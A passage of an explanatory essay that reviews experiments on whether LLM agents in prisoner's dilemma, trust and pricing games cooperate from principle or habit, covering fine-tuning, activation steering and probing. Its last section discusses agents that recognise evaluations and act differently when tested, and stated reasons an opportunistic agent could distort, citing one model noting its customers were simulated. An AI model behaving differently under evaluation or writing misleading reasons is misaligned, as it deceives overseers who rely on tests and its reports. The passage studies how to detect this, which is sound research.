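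The experiment doesn't show which part of the reasoning changed the move. The prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Deleting this statement made almost no difference, but the researchers checked only the version without reasoning, and a model that reasons has more opportunity to use the statement.

Editing the reasoning would be a more direct test. Suppose an agent writes that it will cooperate because its partner could retaliate. The experimenter rewrites the sentence so that the partner cannot retaliate, then lets the model continue and choose. If fear of retaliation caused the cooperation, the agent should defect more often. An edit that changes the wording but not the meaning would serve as a control. The public goods experiment would suit this method because each agent saw its own reasons from the previous five rounds. An experimenter could replace them with a free-rider's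 reasons and see whether contributions fell.

Another test is to remove the payoffs from the prompt. An agent that claims to have compared 15 points with 11 can't do so without the numbers. If it makes the same move anyway and invents figures to support it, the calculation probably didn't determine its choice. Both tests help show whether an agent acts on its stated reasons. Neither establishes that the agent is principled, because an opportunist can also act on its stated reasons.

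### Training a model towards a known motive

Researchers can't look up a commercial model's motive, but they can train a model towards a motive they choose. If the model then cooperates under temptation in unfamiliar games, the training has probably produced a general disposition, but if it cooperates only in the game it trained on, it has more likely learned a habit.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version lost 3 points whenever it defected on a partner that had just cooperated. The researchers call this reward deontological, meaning it enforces a duty whatever the consequences. Another version received a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. Training on moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy a model had learned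 earlier.

The researchers then tried the models on four other games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but two results look more like habit. The utilitarian model kept cooperating in a game where defection would have produced the higher joint payoff. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action labels, the pattern of choices reversed, which suggests that the model had partly learned to prefer a label. When they removed the payoffs from the prompt, its choices became closer to random. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the moral framework generalized.

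In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each example had different payoffs and a step-by-step calculation of the best strategy. One version of GPT-4o learned from examples that maximized its own payoff. The other learned a moral rule that gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would earn if its partner used the same strategy. The second part of the rule is a version of Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

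The game is played once, so a second mover whose partner has cooperated always earns more by defecting and has no retaliation to fear. The moral rule can still favor cooperation. If both players cooperate in either role, each earns R. If both cooperate when moving first but defect when moving second, each earns T half the time and S the other half. With *q* as the believed chance that a partner moving first will cooperate, the rule favors cooperating second when

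2R − (T + S) ≥ q(T − R)

The left side is twice what the agent would lose if everyone in its position defected, and the right side is twice its own expected gain from defecting. The training examples set *q* at 0.33. The table shows how often each version cooperated as second mover after its partner had cooperated.

| T, R, P, S | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version | What the moral rule favors |
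|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 90% | 0% | 32% | Defecting |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Defecting, narrowly |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Cooperating |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 98% | 0% | 100% | Cooperating |
| Two games with R = 75 | 98–100% | 0% | 100% | Cooperating |

These results are useful for calibrating tests of motive, because the researchers knew what each version had learned. A single temptation with no future separated the self-interested version from the moral one almost perfectly. It didn't separate the moral version from ordinary GPT-4o, which cooperated whatever the payoffs were. Only the first game did that, because there the moral rule reaches its limit and calls for defection. (The paper's text gives R as 55 for that game and its table gives 45, but the rule favors defection either way.)

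The moral version didn't apply its rule exactly. It cooperated every time in the second game, even though it reported a 90 percent chance that its partners would cooperate first, which makes the case for defecting much stronger.

Both versions did worse in games they had not trained on. In the trust game, a self-interested partner should keep the investor's money. The self-interested version returned it 55 percent of the time, and did so more often when keeping it paid 90 points than when it paid 80. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get 10. The self-interested version always refused an offer of 15, even though refusing earned it less. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Their moral version always proposed an equal split and accepted the lowest offer 2 percent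 of the time.

They also had the trained models set prices as two competing sellers. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt encouraged long-run profit, the moral sellers charged less than the self-interested ones, and when it encouraged competition, they often charged less than 1.47. The rule should have pushed their prices up towards 1.93, since it has a seller ask what it would earn if its rival set the same price. The training changed the models' behavior outside the original game, but the rule itself didn't carry over to pricing. The models may instead have learned a broader association between morality and low prices, though with only three runs per pairing, even the pricing pattern is uncertain.

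The calculation therefore seems to have carried over fairly well to new payoffs but poorly to new games. An operator who trained an agent to keep agreements in one kind of partnership would have to test it again in a different kind.

### Reading and steering what happens inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. To find a pattern linked to a trait, researchers average the activations for text that shows the trait and for text that doesn't, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They can test whether this direction affects what the model does by adding it to the activations while the model runs, which is known as steering.

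Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, towards and away from altruism. They collected altruistic and selfish answers to fifty moral dilemmas and used them to extract a direction for altruism. They gave the model $100 and asked how much it would hand to another player who had no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism. Steering towards altruism also made the model cooperate more often in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Steering away from it had weaker effects, and beyond a certain strength the model became more generous again, so selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model.

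Strengthening a direction for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving, according to a second model that rated its answers, but made its choices less forgiving in a trust game with a partner that had betrayed it. It recommended sending around $30 as a careful way of "rebuilding confidence". An operator who judged the agent by its reasons would have expected its choices to become more forgiving.

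Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for what the model expects of others. If an experimenter used it to lower an agent's expectation that its partner will cooperate, the agent's own move could help show whether it cooperates because of that expectation or would cooperate anyway. Sun and Zhang tested the direction only on the model's predictions.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced a single choice through the layers of Llama 3 8B. When they decoded the activations at each layer into a move, the result favored defection through about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 percent near the end, before the final layer reduced it to 39 percent. Fixing the activations along one direction at a single layer moved the final probability anywhere from 0 to 92.5 percent.

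It isn't clear what that direction represents. When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction each time, and fixing the model along it produced cooperation little more than half the time. Directions are known to depend on how researchers obtain them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that different types of prompt gave different directions, which also varied in how well they steered the model.

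The claim that the final layer's correction explains differences between models is also doubtful. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that the correction's size matches how three models play when they reason step by step. But Llama 3 70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, 82 percent, and in their own results it almost always defected when it reasoned.

The study's strongest evidence about motive came from changing the prompt. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated when the prompt asked only for a move. The rescaling doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

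| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presents it as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also rescales the payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also calls the moves Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models no longer cooperated steadily in six other dilemmas, which had random payoffs and neutral labels instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect". They cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. The late rise inside Llama 3 8B also disappeared. A model that cooperates because one option is called "Cooperate" is unlikely to keep doing so in a partnership where that word isn't used.

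Neutral labels can create a related problem for steering. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) used "green" for cooperation and "blue" for defection. The internal features the researchers found in a Llama 3 model included ones for green and blue. Strengthening the green feature might raise cooperation simply by making the model more likely to write "green".

Internal evidence could be more useful for detecting inattention, which behavioral tests struggle to separate from principle. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained a simple classifier to tell from Llama 3 8B's activations whether its opponent had been cooperating or defecting, and it was always right. The task was easy because each opponent had made the same move in every round. An experimenter could train a similar classifier to tell whether T is 8 or 20 from the agent's activations as it chooses. If the classifier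 failed, the agent may never have registered the temptation. If it succeeded, the information was present in the activations, but the agent might not have used it.

### What "principle" can mean for a language model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn readers not to treat their agents' behavior as evidence of autonomous intent or moral reasoning. A further objection is that a person who acts on principle understands what the principle requires, cares about it, and can feel bound by it even against their own interest, whereas a language model produces likely text. If it keeps an agreement because people in its training data often do, calling it principled adds a motive that nobody has observed.

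The usual reply is to ignore motive and treat "principled" as a prediction of what an agent will do under temptation. That prediction can be right whether or not the model understands anything. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula with terms for guilt, envy and Kantian morality to GPT-4o's choices, and they likewise treat the result as a compact summary of behavior with no direct psychological meaning.

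This reply seems good enough for deciding whether to rely on an agent, and the definition of a principled cooperator used here requires nothing more. But it requires broad evidence, because a pattern doesn't predict much unless it holds across descriptions of a situation as well as across incentives. An operator who had only rescaled the payoffs could have called the larger Llama and Qwen models principled, but their behavior under the new labels would have shown that this was wrong.

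The definition of principled cooperation is worth keeping even though a three-line script that always cooperates fits it within a single game, because the script can't handle cases its author didn't list. An agent that keeps agreements has to recognize that a price floor, a shared delivery and a loan of stock are all agreements. When we call an agent "principled" rather than just reporting its cooperation rate, we therefore mainly mean that its cooperation carries over to new situations, and the fine-tuned models haven't shown much of that. Using the word in this predictive sense doesn't justify praise or blame, or the assumption that a model would resist being trained out of its rule.

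### When the agent suspects a test

Llama 3 8B defected much more consistently when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma than when it presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. A model that recognizes a famous game causes the same problem for an experimenter as one that suspects it is being evaluated, because what it does in the test doesn't predict what it does elsewhere.

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence for an opportunistic agent to distort, since it can write whatever it expects a reader to approve of. An operator learns something when the agent's reasoning mentions a test, as when Fable 5 noted that its customers were simulated, but can conclude very little when the reasoning doesn't mention one.

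Training can make it harder to tell principled cooperation from opportunistic cooperation. If researchers reward cooperation only in textbook games, a model that learns to cooperate when it recognizes a textbook game gets as much reward as one that learns to cooperate in general. Testing the model on four more textbook games won't reveal which it learned. The pricing task that Lu and colleagues used is better in this respect because it looks like a work assignment.

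Activations are probably harder for a model to disguise than text, but measurements taken during a test may not apply outside it. Researchers could look for a direction in the activations that separates prompts resembling evaluations from ordinary assignments, suppress it, and repeat the temptation. If cooperation fell, the model had probably been cooperating partly because it seemed to be under evaluation. If cooperation didn't fall, researchers would still need to check that the suppression had worked and hadn't also stopped the model from noticing the temptation. Both checks are difficult because such directions are hard to reproduce.

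Operators can also use records from deployment. A surge in demand or a rival's bankruptcy can make defection worthwhile for a deployed agent when it has less reason to think anyone is testing it. Such cases are rare and uncontrolled, but an operator who logs them can compare what the agent did with what it had done in the laboratory.
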